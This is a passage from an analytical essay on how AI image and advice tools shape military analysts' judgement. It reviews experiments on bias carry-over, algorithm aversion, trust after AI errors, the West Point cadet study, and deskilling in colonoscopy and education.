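The first answers matter more here because people gave them before seeing the AI's answer for that set of faces, so they could not have been copying it. On average, 56.3% of these first answers were "more sad", with the share rising from 50.72% in the first 50 trials to 61.44% in the last 50. People's own judgement had moved most of the way to the AI's.

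This is weaker evidence of carry-over than the tissue experiments, because the AI stayed on. Participants knew its answer was coming and might have leaned towards "more sad" partly to avoid being contradicted. But the result shows the drift as it happens, which the tissue experiments show only roughly.

Another group followed the same procedure with answers from other people instead of the AI. Their first answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%, and they switched in only 11% of disagreements. This was partly because the other people were less biased than the AI, so there was less bias to learn.

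Glickman and Sharot also misled some people about the source of the answers to test whether the label mattered. When people saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person, their "more sad" rate rose to 55.3% by the last block, well below the 61.4% among people who knew the answers came from an AI. When they saw human answers but believed they came from an AI, it rose to 54.6%. People therefore picked up more bias when the source was strongly biased and when they believed it was an AI. An analyst might ignore a colleague's bias but adopt the same bias from an AI system that headquarters has approved.

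Glickman and Sharot note that it can be rational for people to move towards a machine's answers if they have good reason to think it is better than they are at a task. But people cannot tell which of its answers are right.

### A simple rule for the drift

A short formula shows how a habit can grow without anyone noticing. Let *b* be the share of sets that a person calls "more sad" and *A* the share that the AI calls "more sad". After each trial, the person's tendency moves a small fraction *α* of the way towards the AI's:

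*b*(next) = *b* + *α*(*A* − *b*)

This is an illustration, not Glickman and Sharot's learning model. Suppose *b* starts at 0.50, *A* is 0.65 and *α* is 0.005. The gap is 0.15, so the first trial raises *b* by 0.00075, which is too little for anyone to notice. But every step goes in the same direction, so half the gap has closed after about 140 trials, and *b* is about 0.62 after 300.

That is close to the 61.44% in the last block, but a different value of *α* would have given a different final figure, so the match isn't evidence for the rule. The rule fits the first 50 trials less well. It gives an average of 51.7%, while real people averaged 50.72%, so they seem to have learned slowly at first and faster later.

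The rule also cannot account for recovery. Once the AI is off, there is no *A* to move towards, so *b* stays where it is. The third experiment of 2023 roughly fits that pattern. In the second, however, the error rate fell from 35% to 18% as soon as the labels disappeared, perhaps because people could return to the rule they had learned at the start. An analyst with a good recognition manual might recover in the same way, but there is no such manual for forecasting an enemy's intentions.

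### Why feedback matters

In the experiment with medical students, nobody told participants whether an answer was right. The AI's labels were the only new information they received, so they had nothing to check the wrong labels against.

Adding feedback to the formula shows what difference it could make. Let *T* be the true share, here 0.50, and let *β* be how strongly the person responds to learning the truth:

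*b*(next) = *b* + *α*(*A* − *b*) + *β*(*T* − *b*)

The person's tendency now settles where the two pulls balance:

*b* = (*αA* + *βT*)/(*α* + *β*)

With no feedback, *β* is zero and *b* settles at the AI's 0.65. If feedback has as much influence as the AI, *β* equals *α* and *b* settles at 0.575, so half of the bias remains. A targeting cell might learn the truth in only one case out of 20, but give each of those cases ten times as much weight as an AI label. Averaged over all cases, *β* is then half of *α*, and *b* settles at 0.60, so two-thirds of the bias remains.

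Feedback in war can also be one-sided. Troops who inspect the wreckage of a supposed launcher may find that it was a fuel truck. They won't inspect a launcher that the tool labelled as a truck, because nobody attacked it. An analyst who picked up both errors from the tool could therefore stop mistaking trucks for launchers but keep mistaking launchers for trucks.

Feedback probably matters, and some experimental evidence supports this. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cabitza and Vicente in which people's later unaided accuracy in diagnosis varied with how they had received AI support, particularly whether they got feedback after each case. They caution that higher accuracy in that study could reflect a shifted cut-off rather than a better ability to tell cases apart. It is too early to say how much feedback an analyst would need.

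### Why consistent errors do more damage

The same formula implies that people should learn little from an AI that errs at random. If the AI errs toward "more sad" on one trial and away from it on the next, the small steps cancel out. They add up when the AI consistently errs in the same direction.

Glickman and Sharot tested this with 120 people who watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage of them moved to the right. Each person worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points on average, and one was equally far off on average but was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. People gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's answer.

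People's estimates leaned to the right by 2.66 points when they worked with the consistently biased algorithm, compared with 0.62 points when they had worked alone. They leaned by 1.15 points with the erratic algorithm, which was not significantly different from working alone. The shift with the biased algorithm was small compared with the algorithm's own 25-point bias, but people had only 30 trials with it. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their bias reached about five points and was growing.

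An armed force can therefore tell little from a tool's accuracy about what its users will learn from it. Two image tools could each label 90% of vehicles correctly, with one spreading its errors across all types of vehicle in all conditions and the other making nearly all of them on fuel trucks at dusk. The second tool is easier to fix once someone has found the pattern, but until then its users can learn to mislabel fuel trucks by seeing the same error repeatedly.

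People also learn from accurate advice. After they worked with the correct algorithm, their own estimates were off by 13.5 points on average instead of 15.0. The medical students who had used the AI made slightly fewer errors than the control group on samples that it had labelled correctly, although there was little room to improve. If a tool is right about most vehicles but consistently wrong about one type, its users may become better at recognising most vehicles and worse at recognising that type.

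People in the dot experiment could not tell which of these was happening to them. They believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had moved their judgement by about the same amount. If an officer asks analysts whether the software has changed how they see things, their answers are weak evidence.

The error can then return to the software through retraining. Suppose the force retrains its tool on labels that analysts have approved, and the analysts have begun to wrongly see launchers at dusk. The new version learns from their mistakes as well as from the old tool's. Glickman and Sharot's network shows how this could get worse with each round. It reproduced a 3% bias when they trained it on accurate labels with that bias added, but its bias was 15% when they trained it on people's inconsistent answers, which had the same 3% bias. Labels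 that tired analysts produce in a hurry would be closer to those inconsistent answers.

### From volunteers to officers

The tissue experiments closely resemble targeting work in some ways. The AI's label appears beside the image, the tool is usually right, its fault affects one type of case, and users seldom learn the correct answer. But the participants and the stakes differ greatly. Students and online volunteers judged an invented disease for course work or a small payment, and the 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes.

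Some of these differences should make an analyst less likely than a volunteer to repeat the AI's mistakes, and others more likely. A trained analyst knows what a launcher looks like from years of other evidence, so 60 labels should influence her less than they influence a volunteer who learned the task ten minutes ago. She also knows that people may die if she is wrong. But she may see 60 labels in a morning and go on using the tool for a year. Vicente and colleagues argue that if a flawed AI can mislead people in a task this easy, it could do more harm in complex ones, where errors are harder to spot. That is plausible for accepting bad advice but less obvious for carry-over, because a mistake in a complex task may also be harder to learn.

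SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports the one case here from professional practice. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Toronto children's hospital, read kidney ultrasounds almost daily and oversaw an AI that predicted how serious a blockage was. The AI was in a silent trial, meaning it ran on real patients' data without informing their care. Rickard found she could anticipate how it would classify a scan. Over three years, the share of children with the condition whom she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%.

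Rickard's colleagues attribute the change to her repeated exposure to the AI and regard it as an improvement. This is a single case with no comparison, and three more years of experience might explain part of the change. Rickard also knew the model far better than an ordinary user would. But the case suggests that an experienced professional can pick up a model's way of judging by watching it work, and she would presumably have picked up a fault the same way. Her team suggests limiting how much clinicians see of a model under trial, especially where one person provides most of the care.

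The biggest gap in the evidence is how long carry-over lasts. The tissue experiments tested people immediately after the AI was switched off, and Vicente and colleagues say future studies should leave an interval before testing. Glickman and Sharot also leave the question open. They came closest to testing it in an experiment with 100 people, some of whom saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers that mostly showed white men. Once the pictures were gone, those people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. This test also came right after they saw the pictures.

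We can only guess whether the analyst whose network fails a month after she started using the tool would repeat the tool's mistakes. None of these experiments used a military task or tested serving officers, so any claim about carry-over in armed forces is extrapolated from people who had little at stake and little to unlearn. The extrapolation is reasonable for the first evening without the tool, particularly for image work with a consistent fault and no feedback, but it becomes less reliable with every week after that.

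An armed force could test whether analysts keep repeating an AI's mistakes by giving some of them a training tool with a known fault, taking it away, and comparing them with colleagues who never had it, both that day and a month later. By the later test, the analysts might also be less accurate because they were out of practice. The testers would therefore have to check whether the analysts were making the tool's own errors, such as mistaking fuel trucks for launchers at dusk, while staying about as accurate as before on everything else.

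## How trust shifts after AI errors, among civilians and cadets

An AI's errors can also make an analyst worse at her job even if she copies none of them. Each time she sees the image tool succeed or fail, she adjusts how much she trusts it, which affects how she uses its next label. If she ends up trusting it too much, she will follow it when it is wrong, and if she trusts it too little, she will ignore it when it is right.

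### Two opposite mistakes

Misplaced trust does harm only under some conditions. Suppose the analyst and the tool disagree about a vehicle that must be either a truck or a launcher, so exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the probability that she is right about vehicles of this kind, *a* the probability that the tool is right, and *r* her estimate of *a*. If their errors are unrelated, she should side with the tool when *a* is greater than *p*. She doesn't know *a*, so she sides with the tool when *r* is greater than *p*.

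Her choice is therefore a mistake only if *p* lies between *a* and *r*. When *r* > *p* > *a*, she defers to a tool that is worse than she is, which leads to commission errors. When *r* < *p* < *a*, she overrules a tool that is better than she is, which is algorithm aversion.

An analyst can trust the same tool too much or too little. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 vehicles, 800 by day and 200 at dusk. It gets 95% right by day and 70% right at dusk, which is 90% overall. The analyst gets 85% right in any light. She would get 900 right if she always followed the tool and 850 if she always ignored it. If she followed it by day and used her own judgment at dusk, she would get 930 right.

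She can't reach 930 with any single level of trust, because trusting the tool more makes her less accurate at dusk and trusting it less makes her less accurate by day. So when she sees the tool make a mistake, her accuracy afterward depends a lot on whether she concludes that it is unreliable in general or only at dusk.

Choosing sceptical people for the job may not help much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier research found a person's general propensity to trust did not predict how they relied on AI. The study looked instead at how much people said they trusted an AI after each decision, on the hypothesis that this would affect their next decision.

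### How researchers discovered algorithm aversion

The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people in all. The algorithms were statistical formulas, much simpler than today's AI.

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how business students had ranked in their class. Some first made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw how accurate the formula's forecasts were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own forecasts or the formula's for ten more students.

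The formula earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the formula's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened in the three other experiments that made this comparison, including two in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the formula's. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the formula do better. Even this group was less likely to choose the formula than people who had not seen its results, although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

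People were more forgiving of human errors than of the formula's. Seeing the formula's results lowered their confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing a person's results lowered their confidence in that person in only one.

However, the formula was not very accurate. Each forecast within five percentile points of a student's true rank earned a dollar, so the formula's bonus of $1.78 means that fewer than two forecasts in ten were that close. People had watched it miss most of the time, which would not happen with a good image tool. They also had to choose one method for all ten students, like the intelligence cell that gives up its ship-tracking tool for a whole deployment, whereas an analyst can accept one label and reject the next.

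People seemed more willing to bet on the formula when the alternative was another participant's forecasts rather than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people who risk being replaced by the algorithm. If so, an experienced image analyst might resist the tool more than her commander does.

Later research showed that aversion to algorithms is far from universal. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Logg and colleagues that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's, and a finding by Castelo and colleagues that aversion is greater in subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. Officers might therefore accept an AI's label on a vehicle more readily than its forecast of what an enemy general will do. That would be sensible, since forecasts are harder to check,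 but it would come from how the task feels rather than knowledge of the tool's record.

### Obvious errors and subtle ones

Modern AI can summarise a long report well and then fail at a task a child could do. One might expect such failures to reduce trust more than failures on hard tasks, and some earlier studies found that people rate a model as less accurate after it errs on an easy task.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Some people saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The auction rules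 gave them an incentive to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and hard ones (25 cents), which surprised the researchers. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them, so what people say about a tool may change without much effect on how they use it.

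If the tool had worked as often for participants as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on its record. That value fell by 20 cents from the best record to the worst, but bids fell by only six. People bid far too little for the best tool and nearly the right amount for the worst. This isn't clear evidence of aversion, because they may have disliked risk or doubted their ability to write good instructions. But it suggests that people can respond to errors in the right direction and still adjust too little.

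Everyone in this experiment saw which attempts had failed. Many errors in military work are too subtle for anyone to notice, and an unnoticed error looks like a success. If a tool errs at rate *e* and its user notices a share *c* of the errors, its apparent accuracy is:

apparent accuracy = 1 − *c*·*e*

If a tool mislabels ten images in 100 and its user notices only two of the errors, it appears to her to be 98% accurate. She may then check less, notice fewer errors and come to believe the tool is even more accurate. An obvious error can interrupt this cycle, because it gives her a reason to check more of the images.

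### Early errors and late ones

The evidence on how the timing of an AI's error affects trust is contradictory. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 online participants to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children from harmful images on social media. Each participant saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous at the start, the end or a random point. A separate group had judged beforehand which mistakes were severe.

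Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe mistake on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a minor mistake on that image. In the military setting, a severe final mistake lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no mistake. The researchers found no significant differences of this kind in the social media setting.

Some participants whose AI began with a mistake came to trust it after it got the rest right. One moderator's opinion went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". But people in the military role who saw a severe mistake at the start tended to stay wary.

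Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes a project with the opposite result, in which early errors reduced trust in an AI more than later ones did. Freel and colleagues also cite conflicting results from experiments with robots.

One possible explanation is that it depends on whether people keep watching. Suppose that after each case a person's trust *T* moves a fraction *α* of the way towards 1 if the AI was right and towards 0 if it was wrong:

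*T*(next) = *T* + *α*(outcome − *T*)

An error lowers trust at once, and each right answer afterwards shrinks the remaining loss by the fraction *α*. If *α* is 0.1, about a quarter of the loss remains after 13 right answers. A late error will therefore look worse than an early one if researchers ask about trust straight after the last case, as they did here. But someone who stops using a tool after an early error never sees the right answers that would have restored their trust. A unit whose new software fails on its first exercise could easily stop using it.

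The experiment is a weak basis for predictions about operators. It had only about 23 people in each of its 16 conditions, and it measured their stated trust, not whether they followed the AI's later advice.

### False alarms and misses

Experiments have often found that false alarms damage people's trust and performance more than misses do, as *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes. This could be partly because people usually discover a false alarm when they investigate and find nothing, but may never learn of a miss. Most of those experiments used difficult detection tasks, though. In one experiment where the mistakes were easy to see, misses and false alarms lowered trust by similar amounts.

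The same paper describes a fault-detection experiment in which the AI sometimes missed the fault and highlighted a sound area. This did more harm than the sum of the harm from a miss alone and a false alarm alone. An image tool would make the same double mistake if it drew a box around a fuel truck and missed a launcher under netting nearby.

False alarms are hard to avoid when threats are rare. Suppose one radar contact in 1,000 is hostile, and a ship's threat software detects 99% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 contacts, it will raise about 20 false alarms and one true one. A watch officer who has investigated 20 alarms and found nothing has good reason to expect the next to be false too, even though the software is much better than chance. If the officer stops responding, the ship loses nearly all the benefit of the software.

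The consequences of errors also differ from those in a laboratory. A false alarm on a train might cause only needless braking and a delay, but if an air defence crew believes one, the crew may kill friendly airmen, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

### Long runs without an error

Trust also changes when the software is right. In the simulated command task described earlier, almost nobody checked the software's advice during a block of trials in which it was always correct. But a run of correct answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. A tool that gets one label in 20 wrong will still get 60 in a row right about 5% of the time. Sixty correct labels in a row are therefore only just enough to make an error rate of 5% or more look unlikely, and if all 60 came at midday, they are not evidence of how well the tool works at dusk.

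Checking also finds fewer errors as tools improve. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, an analyst who rechecks every label finds an error about once in ten checks. At 99% she finds one in 100, and at 99.9% one in 1,000. If each check takes a minute, finding one error at 99.9% takes her about two working days. Checking less is sensible when an error means a wasted spare part, but two days are well worth spending to prevent a strike on civilians.

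Improving a tool can increase the number of errors that get past its user. Suppose a tool makes ten errors in 100 outputs and its user catches eight, so two get past her. An upgrade halves the errors to five, but she relaxes and catches only one, so four get past her. Whether this happens depends on how fast her checking declines as the tool improves, and no armed force has published figures on that.

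### Experience with AI in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how the opinions people already hold about AI, and their experience, affect their response to advice in a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults.

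Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden plane. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

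People with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after its advice, compared with a peak of 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They interpret this as meaning that novices are slightly averse to AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge come closest to relying on it the right amount.

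The curve alone can't establish that, because changing an answer is sometimes right. Better evidence is that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Because the survey compared different people at one time, it cannot show that an individual soldier would move along the curve as she learned more.

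People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested made them more likely to follow its advice, but mainly if they already trusted AI more than average. So a commander who tells a sceptical unit that its new tool has passed its tests may not persuade many of its members.

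Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the military, since relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from civilians. A later experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, gives a reason to doubt this.

### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets in a required international relations course. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes and earned a small amount of course credit.

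The researchers had reasons to expect military personnel to rely on AI either more or less than civilians do. Officers might rely on it more because combat is fast and they know their own limits. But cadets also study military technology and decision-making, have lessons on AI, and expect to use such tools when lives are at stake, which might make them more cautious about relying on it.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
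|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after an AI's advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer after a human analyst's advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was fully tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Easy AI rounds in which people followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Easy AI rounds in which people rejected right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

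Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. The overall rates in the paper's summary tables are higher, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the gap between the groups is similar. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst.

The most important difference between cadets and the public is how often they followed wrong advice. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. This is the strongest direct evidence against assuming that officers will trust AI as readily as the public does.

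Cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, which Kahn and colleagues count as evidence against their prediction that cadets would show less algorithm aversion. Their description of cadets in the abstract as "less prone to cognitive distortion" therefore does not mean that cadets were better at accepting correct advice.

Even that comparison is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But if 702 people each played five easy rounds and got AI advice in about 45% of them, there would be roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, whether or not it contradicted them. The paper's comparison includes 1,592. The cadets' numbers match in the same way, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person. Somebody who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having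 rejected right advice. If so, the 45% figures greatly exaggerate aversion, and they cannot show which group was more averse or whether aversion was more common than automation bias.

Other explanations for the cadets' caution are hard to rule out. The cadets were much better at the task than the public, and people who can tell the planes apart have less reason to take advice. The public's practice score of 52% is about what guessing would produce. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public sample also came from nine countries and was collected in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since then.

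Advice in this experiment was also right only about half the time. People who can do the task do better if they rarely change their minds in response to such poor advice, so stubbornness is hard to distinguish from good judgement here. A fielded tool should be right far more often, and stubbornly rejecting its advice would then lead to more mistakes.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, although in the experiment that adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-placed confidence. In real life it would be, if the assurance were true, so an officer who gives weight to test results depends on whoever reports them to do so accurately.

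Cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while cadets disagreed. The cadets' training may explain these differences, but so may the way the academy selects them, and the researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

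### From cadets to commanders

Cadets are students in their early twenties who have not used a targeting tool for long, been held accountable for a strike, or worked through several nights without sleep. Their mistakes in identifying planes during the experiment had no deadly consequences. The main comparison also covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to check the advice, and the design could not measure omission errors. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid- and late-career officers.

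Few other experiments have tested members of the military. The US Navy's sonar experiment used active-duty personnel but did not track how their trust changed after errors. Kahn and colleagues also cite work by Paul Lushenko on trust in AI within the US military and on cadets' attitudes to future war. Such work can show what kinds of AI military people say they would trust, but not whether they would catch a wrong label.

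The West Point experiment also took place in one sitting, like most research on AI advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of advice at any point into two parts:

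total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference that advice makes to someone receiving it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has had advice all along and someone who has just started receiving it. Suppose a tool raises analysts' accuracy by five points on the first day, but after three months they check its advice so little that habituation lowers their accuracy by seven. They are then two points less accurate than they would be without the tool, but a 12-minute test would still show a gain of five. Habituation can also improve accuracy, if people learn when the tool fails. The cadets' result is close to a measure of the immediate effect, and it can't show in which direction habituation would change it.

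A field experiment that Wang and Baiocchi describe provides a little evidence from a professional making repeated decisions in real cases. A judge decided whether to release defendants before trial, sometimes with an algorithm's recommendation and sometimes without. Imai and colleagues analysed the experiment and found no sign that earlier recommendations affected the judge's later decisions, though they acknowledge that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

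## How relying on AI weakens the skill needed to catch its errors

Using a tool for months can weaken an analyst's own skill, as well as change how much she trusts the tool. With the tool that is 95% right by day and 70% right at dusk, she did best by relying on her own judgement at dusk, when she was 85% right. If a year of approving the tool's labels lowers her own accuracy to 65%, the tool becomes better than she is even at dusk. Her best option is then to follow it all the time, which gets 900 vehicles in 1,000 right instead of 930. Her results get worse even though she trusts the tool exactly as much as she should, because she is no longer skilled enough to correct it.

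Unlike carry-over, skill loss can happen even if the tool makes no mistakes. A nearly perfect tool may cause the most skill loss, because people then have the least reason to do the work themselves. An analyst who is out of practice also makes many kinds of mistakes, not just those the tool makes, and they stay hidden until the network goes down or the tool cannot identify something.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace this idea to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most. They add that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the knowledge needed to take over from it. Theirs is a position paper, so measurements of skill loss have to come from other studies.

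### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The strongest measured case comes from Poland, where doctors used AI to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines four centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. It compares examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

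The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

However, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The fall in detection was also largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, so part of it may have been a return to normal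 after an unusually good period.

Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) point out that other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if doctors had really lost skill. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already declined. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

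Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI. An analyst might recover her concentration much faster than a lost skill.

A later trial in Norway found no significant decline in doctors' polyp detection after they lost access to AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from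 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterward. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

This doesn't rule out skill loss. The experienced doctors' result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall of about five points, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose practice.

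Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any decline in skill may therefore fade once people work without AI again. If that applies to the analyst, she is most at risk in the first days after the tool fails.

### Reasoning after help from a chatbot

Experimenters can separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes by randomly assigning who gets it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 online volunteers. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text, some with a chatbot beside the task. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. In the fraction experiments, the researchers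 had given the chatbot the correct solutions, so participants had no consistent AI mistake to carry over to the problems they tried alone.

In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. The way the researchers excluded participants may have inflated that gap. They removed people who did badly in the first part, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. In the reading experiment, the figures were 76% and 89%. Former AI users also skipped more problems in all three experiments, although the difference in the second could have been due to chance.

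People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The group without AI had just practised on similar problems, while many AI users had not, and the AI users may have been less willing to make an effort once the help was gone. Participants earned the same for right and wrong answers, whereas an analyst with lives at stake would have far more reason to persist.

Studies over longer periods have found declines too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. A chatbot raised students' scores on mathematics practice by 48%, but those who had used it scored 17% lower than other students in a later exam without it. In another trial, by Barcaui, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

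In a 2026 working paper described by the trade publication PPC Land, Stromberg, Lei and Wu tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. They concluded that AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on catching errors, because it tested skills that people need to supervise AI. Software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it. They scored 17% lower on a quiz, according to Fan, and did not finish significantly faster. Anthropic, an AI company, notes in its own account of the trial that people will still need such skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

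Other experiments found no loss, or even a gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked 211 undergraduates to study a new topic and write an essay under supervision. Those given AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A smaller gain remained a week later. It lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them.

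In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who used AI did better at a board task than people who didn't, but there was no reliable difference between the groups once the AI was removed. The AI users still rated their unaided performance higher than the other group rated theirs. Among AI users, those who did best with help tended to do worse without it. An officer who picks the analyst with the best record on an AI tool could therefore be picking someone who would struggle when the tool fails.

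How people use the AI may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, a chatbot that gave hints raised practice scores even more than the version that gave solutions, and its users showed no detectable deficit in the exam. But in most of the other experiments, people chose whether to ask for answers or explanations, and keener students may have chosen explanations. A targeting tool resembles the chatbot that gave solutions, since it presents a label before the analyst has tried to work one out.

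### How junior officers learn to judge

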